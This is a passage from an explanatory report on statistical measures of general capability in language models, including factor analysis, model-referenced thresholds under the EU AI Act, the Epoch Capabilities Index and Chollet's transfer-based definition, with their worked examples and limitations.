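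They then calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. The correlation is 1 if the standardised scores on both tests are identical, 0 if the scores have no linear relationship, and negative if models that do well on one test tend to do badly on the other.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, calculated the correlations among twelve tests for 591 language models. The tests include HellaSwag, in which a model must identify the most plausible continuation of a short scene; GSM8K, a set of school math word problems; and a set of questions about passages on European history.

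| | HellaSwag | GSM8K | European history |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 1 | 0.68 |
| European history | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1 |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most across models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give more variation. For this matrix, the weights are 0.580, 0.546 and 0.605. Multiplying the first row by them gives 1 × 0.580 + 0.58 × 0.546 + 0.79 × 0.605 = 1.375, which is 2.37 times the first weight. The other two rows also give 2.37 times their corresponding weights, and this property identifies a principal component.

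The multiplier, 2.37, is the component's eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the weighted sum. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so each standardised test has a variance of 1 and the total for the three tests is 3. The first component therefore accounts for 2.37 ÷ 3 = 79 percent of the total variance. The second component, which captures as much of the remaining variance as possible, accounts for 15 percent, and the third accounts for 6 percent.

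If all n tests had the same positive correlation r with one another, the first component's share would be:

(1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

If every pair of tests in a set of twelve has a correlation of 0.5, the first component explains 54 percent of the variance. If the correlation is 0.73, it explains 75 percent. With only four tests, a correlation of 0.5 is enough for the first component to explain 63 percent, so using fewer tests makes it look more dominant.

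### Factor analysis

A principal component includes everything that makes scores vary, including luck and badly worded questions. Factor analysis tries to separate what the tests share from what is peculiar to each. With one factor, the model for test j is:

z_j = λ_j × f + e_j

Here z_j is a model's standardised score on test j, and f is the model's position on the factor. The loading λ_j measures how strongly the test depends on the factor, and e_j is the part of the score unique to the test. If the factor is the only thing the tests have in common, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings.

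In the example, the loadings are 0.82 for HellaSwag, 0.71 for GSM8K and 0.96 for European history. Multiplying any two loadings gives the correlation between those tests in the matrix (0.82 × 0.71 = 0.58, 0.82 × 0.96 = 0.79 and 0.71 × 0.96 = 0.68). Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variance that the factor accounts for. The three squares average 0.70, so the factor accounts for 70 percent of the total variance, compared with 79 percent for the principal component.

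Some researchers report a factor's share of the common variance, which excludes the variance unique to each test. With a single factor that share is 100 percent by definition, so it is informative only when the analysis extracts more than one. The same data can therefore yield 70, 79 or 100 percent, and two studies' percentages are comparable only if they are percentages of the same quantity.

Many researchers use parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. They generate random tables the same size as the real one and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is higher than the corresponding eigenvalue in 95 percent of the random tables.

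The choice of tests matters at least as much as the method. Three of the twelve tests, covering law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous knowledge, correlate with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. In a principal component analysis of those three, the first component explains 99 percent of the variance. Replacing them with HellaSwag and two sets of elementary mathematics questions lowers that share to 59 percent. The two mathematics sets come from the same MMLU subject but correlate at only 0.35, while health and European history correlate at 0.94. The mathematics sets are short and therefore noisy, but that explains only part of the difference.

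### Spearman's g

The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the general factor in 1904, after observing that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He called it g, for general intelligence. According to Ilić and Gignac, the average correlation between human mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and g typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance. The general factor is at the top of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy of abilities.

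Psychologists agree that the correlations exist but disagree about what causes them. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, and others have identified it with the efficiency of the nervous system or with a particular brain network. On these views, having more g causes people to do better on many tests. Supporters point out that separately constructed sets of tests yield nearly the same g, with correlations above 0.95, and that g predicts education and job performance.

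The opposing view is that g is only a summary. Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on many small mental processes and that scores correlate because the tests use some of the same ones. Suppose people have 100 unrelated skills and each test uses 60 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share 36 skills on average, so their correlation will be about 36 ÷ 60 = 0.6. The first component of twelve such tests would account for about 63 percent of the variance, even though nobody in this population has a general ability. Another theory, mutualism, holds that abilities start out separate and strengthen one another as they develop, as when reading helps a child learn history.

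In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applies the same question to language models. Their scores might rise together because the models share a mechanism, which would make the factor something like a cause. The scores might also rise together because developers train on much the same internet text, or because later models are better at everything.

How far a regulator can rely on a general factor depends on why models' scores correlate across tests. If a common mechanism produces the scores, a model's high score on the factor is evidence about its performance on untested tasks. If the factor only summarises overlapping tests, it supports predictions about similar tests and little else.

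### What researchers have found in language models

Early studies found different numbers of factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next words of a text). These accounted for 33, 17 and 31 percent of the variance respectively. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, which is hard to explain with a single ability.

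The sample was small, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. The three factors also correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51, so the result is compatible with a weaker general factor underlying all three.

Ilić and Gignac started with far more models, 3,862 from a public leaderboard, and removed near-duplicates because developers often upload many slight variants of one model. All the correlations among the twelve tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 percent of the total variance. They had also expected four narrower factors, matching four human abilities, but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading.

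This general factor is stronger than the one found in people, though the comparison favors the models. None of the tests measured spatial ability, and Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that using such similar tests may have inflated the factor's share of the variance. They call the factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only what the models have learned.

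*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) covers 4,395 models and 19 kinds of puzzle, including detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as they change places. The largest factor accounted for 72 percent of the common variance, but parallel analysis supported keeping five factors.

More recent models show a similar pattern. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75 percent of the total variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

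*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed a July 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, which included benchmarks of paid professional work and of agents using tools, as well as academic tests. Zhu counted each reasoning setting of a model as a separate configuration. Of the 421 configurations with enough scores to include, the main analysis used the 96 that had results on all twelve benchmarks. The first principal component explained 79.4 percent of the total variance. Its eigenvalue was 9.53, while the second component's was 0.91, below the parallel analysis threshold of 1.57.

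| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | 33% of total variance, in a three-factor solution |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of common variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% of total variance (principal component) |

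### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in 2023 and early 2024 and has since declined. The fall from 92 to 64 percent cited in *When benchmark inferences do not compose* comes from this analysis. Krakauer grouped models by release period and ran a separate principal component analysis on four benchmarks for each group. The result was 92 percent for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 percent for seven released between then and September 2024, and 64 percent for those released later.

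The last period contains only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few for parallel analysis. A calculation from the middle period shows that the 64 percent means little. Krakauer shuffled that period's seven models' scores on each benchmark to remove any real relationship between the benchmarks. The first component still explained at least 64 percent of the variance in 5 percent of shuffles. With four models, chance would produce a share that large more often.

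Krakauer's better evidence comes from the first two of these periods, with seven models in each tested on five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92 to 77 percent, and parallel analysis kept one factor both times. Krakauer's explanation is that developers had all been building larger versions of the same design, and then began to specialise in areas such as coding and long chains of reasoning. That is plausible, but fourteen models is a small sample for establishing a trend.

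Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores of 19 models and examined the correlations that remained. Most were negative, with an average of −0.24, but most of this result is arithmetic. When five tests have nearly equal weights in the first component, removing it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to about zero, so the average correlation has to be close to −0.25. Krakauer takes the negative correlations as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but their pattern is more informative than their average. Competition mathematics went with graduate-level science, while school mathematics went with coding, so there may be two narrower abilities beneath the general one.

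Zhu's larger and later sample still has a single dominant factor, well after reasoning models became common. This does not rule out some decline in the factor's strength, because Zhu analysed models from all release dates together. Mixing old and new models strengthens the factor, since the old ones tend to be worse at everything. Krakauer's 19 models were also analysed together, and the first component explained 90 percent of the variance.

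### Release date and model size

In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in models' positions on the general factor (an R² of 0.505). To control for release date, Zhu used it to predict each model's benchmark scores, then analysed the differences between actual and predicted scores. For example, if models released in March average 60 percent on a test, a March model that scores 66 percent has an adjusted score of +6 points.

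Zhu extracted three factors for this comparison and calculated the first one's share of the common variance, which fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop. Parallel analysis still kept one factor after the adjustment. Krakauer made a similar adjustment, and the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, with all the correlations between benchmarks still positive.

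The general factor partly reflects progress over time, but models released at the same time also differ in overall ability. Zhu points out that the part that tracks release date also reflects real differences in ability, because newer models are trained on better data with better methods.

Kearns argues that the general factor in earlier studies is best explained as a stand-in for a model's number of parameters. Size accounted for 47 percent of the variation in Kearns's largest factor. In Ilić and Gignac's study, larger models also tended to score higher on the general factor, with a correlation of 0.54. But when Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between puzzles fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the level found in humans.

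Kearns's preferred statistical model, which controls for size, replaces the dominant factor with three that have 41, 36 and 14 percent of the common variance. The split comes from the model's transformation of the scores, which allows for guessing and for the limits at 0 and 100 percent. Controlling for size contributed almost nothing. When Kearns transformed the scores but left size out, the three largest factors had 41, 37 and 14 percent.

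### Predicting a test from the others

Even if one factor dominates, the smaller ones may contain useful information. Zhu tested this by leaving out one benchmark at a time and predicting models' scores on it from the other eleven. Zhu also set some models aside when fitting the factors and the prediction formula, so that neither used the scores being predicted.

Zhu predicted models' missing scores on the four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, using either only a model's average score on the other benchmarks or its positions on three factors. With ridge regression, a linear method that keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise, the average explained 77.1 percent of the variance in the missing scores and the three factors explained 80.8 percent. The gain is small, but its confidence interval excludes zero.

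The three factors also did better than the simple average on most of the other eight benchmarks, so their advantage is not limited to professional work. But when Zhu instead used two methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well, the simple average predicted results on all four work benchmarks better than the factors did.

Whether the evidence favors one ability or several thus depends partly on the test. Parallel analysis finds no second factor large enough to stand out from chance in a sample of 96, but the extra detail still slightly reduces prediction errors under linear methods. Zhu recommends running both tests before claiming that a new benchmark measures something distinct.

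On its own, the first of the three factors accounted for only 11 percent of the variance in the missing scores. The plain average accounted for far more, and it is also easier to explain in court.

### The factor as a legal measure

A general factor describes how scores vary across a population of models, not the range of tasks that any one model can do. The three-test example illustrates the difference. The models below are invented, but their component scores use the weights calculated above and the averages and standard deviations from Ilić and Gignac's sample.

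| Model | HellaSwag | GSM8K | European history | Component score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 40% | 90% | 1.73 |
| B | 72% | 87% | 61% | 1.75 |
| C | 62% | 7% | 46% | −0.87 |

The first component score ranks models by overall performance, so a cutoff on it would be a cutoff on capability rather than generality. Model A is one standard deviation above average on every test. Model B is average on two tests and outstanding at school mathematics, yet it gets almost the same score as A. Model C is as even as A but half a standard deviation below average on every test, so its score is negative. The averages, standard deviations and weights come from the other models in the sample, so a regulatory score based on them would also change with the choice of those models.

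A strong factor does not show that the models tested are general. If a researcher tested a thousand speech-transcription programs in twelve languages, the better programs would probably score higher in most of the languages. The first component would then be large, even though the programs could only transcribe speech. Conversely, if a hundred models all scored 95 percent on every test, there would be no factor, however broad the models were, because their scores would not vary.

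The studies also leave out narrow models, which a generality threshold is supposed to separate from general ones. A chess engine, for example, cannot answer history questions, so it does not appear in the data. Zhu kept only configurations with scores on at least eight benchmarks, and warns that the conclusions apply only to models on that leaderboard. Kearns doubts that language models form a population in the statistical sense, partly because companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests.

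Including narrow models could eliminate the general factor. If three programs, for chess, weather forecasting and translation, each score 100 percent on their own task and 0 on the other two, the correlation between any two tasks is −0.5 and there is no general factor. Adding many chatbots of varying quality may restore positive correlations. The size of the factor then depends on how many programs of each kind are in the sample, so it doesn't show whether a particular program is narrow.

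The result also depends on whether variants of one model are counted separately. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the first factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5 to 90.2 percent. A statute that relied on the factor would have to specify what counts as a separate model.

A dominant factor is still useful to a regulator because it lets a few tests stand in for many. If models' scores on a dozen benchmarks rise and fall together, running all twelve adds cost and little information. Burnell and colleagues suggested in 2023 that benchmarks could be shortened to tasks that represent each broad ability. In Zhu's results, predictions of a model's score on one benchmark from its average on the others were typically off by a little under half a standard deviation.

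These predictions are accurate enough for clear cases. If the errors follow a bell curve, a model whose predicted score is 1.5 standard deviations above a cutoff has less than one chance in a thousand of being below it. If the predicted score is only half a standard deviation above the cutoff, the chance is about one in seven, and the regulator should run the missing test.

The saving applies only to tests that resemble those already in the data. Zhu left out the leaderboard's one benchmark involving images because too few models had a score on it. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a set of visual reasoning puzzles as images, the models' scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their averages on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but a regulator who inferred a model's visual reasoning ability from its average on standard benchmarks could be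 badly wrong.

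## Setting the standard against other models

A general factor places each model relative to the others in a sample. Lawmakers can turn such a comparison into a cutoff by naming a reference model and requiring other models to do at least as well. The resulting score is model-referenced, meaning it compares a model's performance with that of other AI models instead of people.

### "The most advanced" models in EU law

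EU law already has a standard set against other models, but it determines which general-purpose models belong in the AI Act's "systemic risk" tier, not which models are general. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* (consolidated text dated 27 July 2026), a model belongs in this tier if technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks", show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also place a model there if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

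The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises whenever a company releases a better model. The definition does not specify how many models count as the most advanced, which might range from one or two on a strict reading to several dozen on a loose one.

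For now the working test is the presumption above 10^25 FLOP, and Article 51 contains no benchmark scores. Recital 111 calls for benchmarks that supplement the compute figure and strongly predict generality, capabilities and systemic risk. In February 2026 the Commission gave priority to reviewing the compute threshold and ranked the systemic-risk criteria lower, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

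### Four benchmarks and a reference model

The most detailed plan for replacing compute with test scores comes from Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. It belongs to the same collection of outside studies for the Joint Research Centre as the framework by Burden and colleagues. The method has three steps:

1. Run many models on the same benchmarks.
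2. Standardise the scores and take the weights from the first principal component.
3. Choose a reference model. Its weighted score is the cutoff.

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend six benchmarks, two of which test models as agents, but their worked example uses four. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options per question. GPQA-diamond consists of science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems, and HumanEval has 164 short programming problems. Let M, G, L and H be a model's results on these four tests, in that order, as fractions between 0 and 1. The formula is then:

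Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

For illustration, they chose OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model. The best model to fall short of it was Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral:

- GPT-4o: 2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 = 0.977
- Mistral Large: 2.60 × 0.697 + 3.27 × 0.419 + 2.30 × 0.556 + 1.98 × 0.866 − 5.25 = 0.926

The published scores are 0.993 and 0.942. Both are 0.016 higher than the scores calculated from the printed coefficients, because Hobbhahn and colleagues rounded the coefficients for print but used the full ones in their calculations. The gap between the two models is 0.051 with either set of coefficients.

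Mistral Large solved about 142 of HumanEval's 164 problems. Each further problem would add 1.98 ÷ 164 = 0.012 to its score, so four more would leave it just below GPT-4o and five more would put it above.

The four benchmarks count almost equally despite their different coefficients. On the standardised scores, their weights are 26, 25, 25 and 23 percent. GPQA-diamond has the largest coefficient because models' scores on it vary least, so each percentage point separates more models. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore offer a simpler version in which the score is a plain average. GPT-4o averages 63.8 percent and Mistral Large 63.5. The plain average is far easier to explain to a court, and in this sample the same nine of the 33 models reach the cutoff, including GPT-4o.

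To avoid the expense of running every test on weaker models, a developer would begin with MMLU-Pro and stop if the model scored below 65 percent. The next stage would be GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with minimum scores of 40 and 45 percent, and only models that passed would take the remaining tests. The percentages are illustrative.

The choice of reference model matters much more than the weights. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o because they compiled the data in February 2025. By July they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. Their table includes neither, but it does include o1-preview, an early version of o1. With that as the reference, only two of the 33 models would pass instead of nine. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice to the enforcement authority, which would have to decide which models are "the most advanced" before it could use the formula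 to identify them.

### How easily the result changes

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much small changes to the scores or the set of benchmarks affect the ranking. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to every score reversed the order of about 9 of the 528 possible pairs of the 33 models. Leaving out any one benchmark reversed between 18 and 23 pairs. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes.

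The ranking as a whole is stable, but a legal cutoff mainly affects the models closest to it. If HumanEval had used a different set of 164 problems of similar difficulty, Mistral Large's score on it would typically differ by 2.7 percentage points. That alone would change its total by 0.053, slightly more than the gap between its total and GPT-4o's.

Some of the errors in the table are much larger. DeepSeek-R1, then one of the strongest reasoning models, ranks 31st of 33 with a score of −2.658 because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues point this out and warn that there may be other such cases. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, is probably one, since it solved 80 percent of the programming problems but got under 3 percent on each of the other three tests. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3 percent on the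 hardest mathematics problems, slightly above o1-preview. That figure may come from the statistical method that filled in a few missing scores.

The table is only a proof of concept, and a regulator would run the tests more carefully. But a badly run test of one model also affects the others, because the averages and weights in the formula come from the whole table. Under the staged procedure, R1's 49.9 percent on MMLU-Pro would have ended its evaluation at the first test.

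A developer could cause the same failure on purpose by setting a low token limit. The suggested instructions for the four tests specify the style of prompt, the randomness setting and the number of runs, but no minimum number of tokens. Hobbhahn and colleagues do propose that the regulator's result override the developer's if the regulator gets a substantially better score with the same methods. They would also forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and they expect companies to avoid low scores to protect their reputations. Reputation is a weak deterrent near the cutoff, where missing five extra programming problems lowers a model's score on one benchmark by only three percentage points.

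### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a larger model-referenced scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 component benchmarks. Models do not all have to take the same tests. If some models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, which lets Epoch compare models that took only one of them.

The method is item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

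Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch estimates C, D and α together from the test results and gives each model a score with a 90 percent interval. Epoch includes a model only if it has at least four benchmark results between 10 and 90 percent.

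The ARC-AGI puzzles, for example, have a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. The formula gives an expected score of 3 percent for GPT-4o, at 128.8, and 97 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, is equally difficult but has a slope of only 0.08, so the two models' expected scores are 21 and 80 percent.

The numbers are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. In the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, Fable 5 had the highest score.

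The table compares seven models on the two scales. The ECI figure for GPT-4o is for the May 2024 version.

| Model | Score by Hobbhahn and colleagues | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 3.107 | 141.5 | 138.6–142.8 |
| o1-preview | 2.792 | 135.8 | 132.2–139.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.827 | 133.1 | 128.6–135.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.993 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| Mistral Large | 0.942 | 128.8 | 124.4–130.8 |
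| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.523 | 129.0 | 124.7–130.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −2.658 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |

DeepSeek-R1 is near the bottom of one scale and well above GPT-4o on the other. GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B are too close on the ECI to tell which is strongest. If a model's interval includes the cutoff, a regulator using the index could treat the model's status as undecided and test it further.

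A model's score on the index can also shift slightly after release, even if the model has no new results, because Epoch refits the whole scale when it adds data. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September they were 162.5 and 161.7. A law that used the index would have to specify the date of the version it relies on.

### Whether the method can separate general from narrow

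The 33 models in the example are all language models, and the EU's higher tier covers only models that already count as general-purpose. To set the lower threshold with the same method, a legislature would have to choose a much weaker reference model, such as the least capable one it still considers general.

A chess engine would fall below that line because it cannot answer any of the questions, and four zeros give a score of −5.25. It would have no score on the ECI. But a specialist in two of the tested subjects can match a broad model. A hypothetical program that solved every mathematics and programming problem and answered nothing else would score 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25 = −0.97. Claude 3 Sonnet, a general chatbot from 2024, scored −0.969.

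The index has the same limitation. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a model built for programming, has an ECI of 95.6, and the general-purpose LLaMA-7B has 96.0. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own domain. A low score can therefore mean that a model is narrow or that it is weak at everything.

Comparing models with the reference one domain at a time works better. With Claude 3 Sonnet as the reference, the hypothetical specialist would pass two of the four benchmarks, so a rule requiring three would classify it as narrow. The method is then a pass count with a model as the standard of competence, and the choice of domains again affects the result.

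Even then, almost all the language models that companies now release would score above a low reference. The September data include more than fifty models from 2026, and the lowest-scoring of them, Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B, has an ECI of 142.4, compared with 126.2 for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. A reference high enough to split the 2026 models would separate stronger general models from weaker ones, which the EU's higher tier already does.

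### People or models as the yardstick

Comparing models with one another is much cheaper than comparing them with people. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest excluding benchmarks that cost more than about $1,000 to run or take one skilled person more than three days. Six benchmarks within those limits would cost at most about $6,000 and take one person at most 18 days. A human-referenced standard requires testing new groups of people whenever the questions change.

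A score set against other models is harder to interpret than one set against people. A legislator can learn little about what a model can do from "at least as capable as GPT-4o", while "better than half of adults at reasoning" is fairly clear. The distances between scores on a model-referenced scale are also disputable. Epoch AI considers a rise from 100 to 110 on its index to be, in theory, as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of such intervals. This matters more for a rule such as "within ten points of the leader" than for a cutoff at a named model, which requires only that models be ranked in order.

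Applying that rule to the September data gives a cutoff of 145.1 at the end of 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro led with 155.1. GPT-5, at 150, was in the top tier. On 23 April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7. That raised the cutoff to 151.7, and GPT-5 dropped out less than nine months after its release. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April with a score of 151.0, would have been in the tier for three days.

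Raising the cutoff that April did not change GPT-5. If it could help someone make a weapon before, it could still do so afterwards. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed updates would exempt some models in this way. An older model arguably adds little danger once stronger ones are available, but only if the stronger ones are equally easy to misuse. If their developers have added better safeguards, a criminal may choose the older model.

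Fixed standards have the opposite problem. If the authority had chosen Claude Sonnet 4 (ECI 142.3) as its reference in July 2025 and kept it, every 2026 model in the September data would have passed. With o1 (ECI 142.7) as the reference, all but two would have passed. A standard fixed at the level of the median adult would probably also eventually cover almost every new language model, at least in text-only domains.

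Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models fixed and moving compute thresholds would capture. About 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and they forecast that the cumulative total would reach between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. A threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run to date would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. That annual number stays fairly steady, while the number of new models above the fixed threshold grows each year. For an agency with limited staff, this is a strong argument for a moving threshold.

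Moving thresholds can also be unfair to developers, because a company's duties depend on what its competitors release. A small firm could plan for a year of testing and find after a few weeks that none is required. It could also release a model just before a leading company does and bear costs that a competitor avoids by releasing slightly later. Large companies have some control over the threshold. In the example above, OpenAI frees GPT-5 from the top tier by releasing its own stronger model. Human standards do not depend on competitors' releases, though the choice of comparison group can favour some models over others.

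A law could require a model to meet both standards or only one. If a model had to pass a fixed human standard and also be within ten points of the leader, GPT-5 would still have left the tier in April 2026. If either condition were enough, GPT-5 would have stayed for as long as it met the human standard, and so would nearly every later model.

Using each standard for a different decision avoids much of this problem. A fixed human standard, applied domain by domain, could determine whether a model counts as general and is subject to basic duties such as documentation. Comparison with the current leaders could determine which general models the regulator examines most closely. If GPT-5 dropped out of the top group, the regulator would stop prioritizing it, but the basic duties would still apply. Safeguards against a specific danger, such as help with making a pathogen, could depend on a fixed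 test of that ability and remain in force even as stronger models appeared.

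## Testing transfer to unfamiliar kinds of task

Domain counts, averages and rankings all depend on how well a model does tasks that somebody has already listed. Some researchers think these are the wrong measures because they define generality as the ability to learn new kinds of task. By that definition, a program that has mastered fifty games through extensive practice may be less general than one that has mastered five and can learn a sixth in an afternoon. Evaluators who accept the definition will want to measure transfer, which is how much training on some tasks improves performance on tasks of a different kind.

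### Buying skill with data

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, makes the best-known case for this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Anyone who plays chess well had to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other subjects. A chess engine's skill isn't evidence of that ability, because its programmers worked out how to play and wrote that into the software.

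A program that learns from data can have the same weakness. Chollet describes one that stores every situation it has met with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by copying the response to the most similar stored one. With unlimited training data, it could play any given video game well, but it would be helpless at a game it had not been trained on. OpenAI Five, which played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2, beat top human players in 2019. But it could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, non-champion players found reliable ways to beat it.

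Developers can study every task on a list they know, solve it and build the solution into the system, so a longer list doesn't help. Chollet therefore wants tests that are new to the developers as well as to the system.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. In slightly simplified notation:

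I = average over tasks T of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

- θ is the level of skill required on the task, and ω is the value that the evaluator places on reaching it.
- C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum runs over all such courses.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the system still has to work out after it has learned to do the training examples perfectly.
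- P is prior knowledge, the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- E is experience, the amount of new and relevant information that the system receives in training, on the same scale.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on one task, so an ordinary benchmark would rank them equal. For both, ω × θ = 1, GD = 0.6 and P = 0.2 (all figures here are invented). The first needs experience of 0.4 and scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) = 1, while the second needs 1.0 and scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5.

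Nobody can calculate these scores for real systems, because GD, P and E all depend on the length of the shortest program that does a task, the same uncomputable quantity that appears in Legg and Hutter's formula. The scores also apply to whatever does the learning. For a game-playing network, that is the training software that produced it, but a law on AI models has to classify the finished network. The distinction is less clear for language models, which can learn from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights.

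### Three quantities an evaluator can measure

The simplest substitute for Chollet's formula is a model's success rate, without practice, on a held-out task family, which is a kind of task that its developers kept out of training. Zhu's method of predicting scores on one benchmark from scores on the others doesn't measure the same thing, because developers may have trained the models for all of the benchmarks.

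An evaluator can also count the examples a model needs to reach a set score. Suppose a regulator invents a code for cataloguing museum objects and sets a target of 80 percent accuracy. One model might reach the target after 20 examples and another after 2,000.

The most developed measure is the amount of data that earlier training saves. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained models on ordinary text, fine-tuned them on the programming language Python, and compared them with models of the same size trained only on Python. In a hypothetical example, a model trained on text reaches a certain error rate after fine-tuning on 2 million characters of Python, while a new model of the same size needs 90 million. The earlier training has saved 88 million characters, reducing the amount of Python needed by a factor of 45.

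When Python was scarce, the saving followed a simple formula:

D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

D_T is the amount of data saved and D_F is the amount used for fine-tuning, both in characters. N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary. For models trained on text, k was 19,000 and α was 0.18. For models trained on an equal mix of text and code in other languages, k was 210,000 and α was 0.096. In both cases, β was 0.38. The table applies these coefficients to hypothetical models.

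| Earlier training | Parameters | Python used | Python saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 100 million | 1 million | 250 million |
| Text | 100 million | 10 million | 380 million |
| Text | 1 billion | 1 million | 600 million |
| Text and other code | 100 million | 1 million | 870 million |

The first and third models were trained on the same text, but the larger one saves 2.4 times as much data. Whether a model met a legal cutoff on data saved would therefore depend partly on its size. The cutoff would also have to specify the amount of fine-tuning data, because the saving per character of that data falls from 250 to 38 between the first row and the second.

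The saving can even be negative. When Python data was plentiful, the smallest models did worse if they had trained on text first. Hernandez and colleagues tested only Python as a target, and they do not know whether the formula holds for other pairs of tasks.

### The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI series is the main attempt to test AI systems on unfamiliar tasks. In the first version, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Scores stayed below 20 percent until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). A harder version followed in 2025. The winning score in its annual competition rose from 24 percent that year to 91 percent in December 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

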